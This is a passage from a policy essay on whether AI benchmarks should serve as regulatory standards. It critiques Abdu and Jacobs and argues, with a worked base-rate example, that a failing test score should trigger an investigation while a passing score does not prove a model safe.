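Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on statements by companies, officials and campaigners. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that produces AI benchmarks, described them as both technical tools and "diplomatic levers". Such statements show that people use the language of standards for political ends, but not how often it has misled lawmakers. One example even suggests the opposite. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs read this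 as an argument for delaying regulation, but he was also plainly admitting that the tests weren't ready to serve as standards.

The history of screw threads is a partial counterexample to their preferred order, because Whitworth's thread worked well for decades before a committee deliberated over it. But workshops agreed that nuts should fit bolts, and anyone could see whether they did. There is no such agreement on what makes a chatbot fair or safe, so the objection is strongest for the tests a regulator would most like to have, and weaker for a test of whether a program runs.

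Abdu and Jacobs also overgeneralize when they describe evaluations as products of ad hoc releases with little concern for conflicts of interest. That description fits many company benchmarks, but not AILuminate, which an open working group developed. They concede that companies have captured formal standards bodies too, and that making evaluations more like standards would not solve the problem by itself. They want policymakers to agree on standards before choosing evaluations, and to ensure that the public interest is meaningfully represented in both.

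### Using the tests in the meantime

The best argument for relying on existing evaluations starts with how long an official standard could take. ISO and the EU's standards bodies are still working on key documents for AI, while developers release new models every few months. A court hearing an injured patient's case can't wait for a committee to finish. Judge Learned Hand couldn't wait either when he decided The T.J. Hooper, as he had no standard for radios on tugs to consult.

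Tests can also be useful without being authoritative. NIST says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a stronger claim for the June order. It says that a government benchmark is a sound basis for reviewing models if it can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is right if the benchmark can do that, but the test is classified, so the public can't check its quality. Outsiders can at least find the mistakes in a mediocre public test, as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam.

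An official can learn more from an imperfect test when it flags a model than when it passes one. Suppose 10% of new models have some dangerous ability, and a test flags 60% of those models but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 60 dangerous ones and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 57% chance of being dangerous. Of the 895 that pass, 40 are dangerous, or 4.5%. A flag is therefore ample reason to investigate, but a pass is a poor reason to stop looking, because it only reduces the probability of danger by about half.

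An agency or a developer's own framework could therefore require further investigation whenever a model does badly on a named test, without treating a good score as proof of safety. Using current benchmarks this way would largely avoid Abdu and Jacobs's objection. The legal duty would be to investigate, and a developer could replace the test with a better one without renegotiating what counts as safe.
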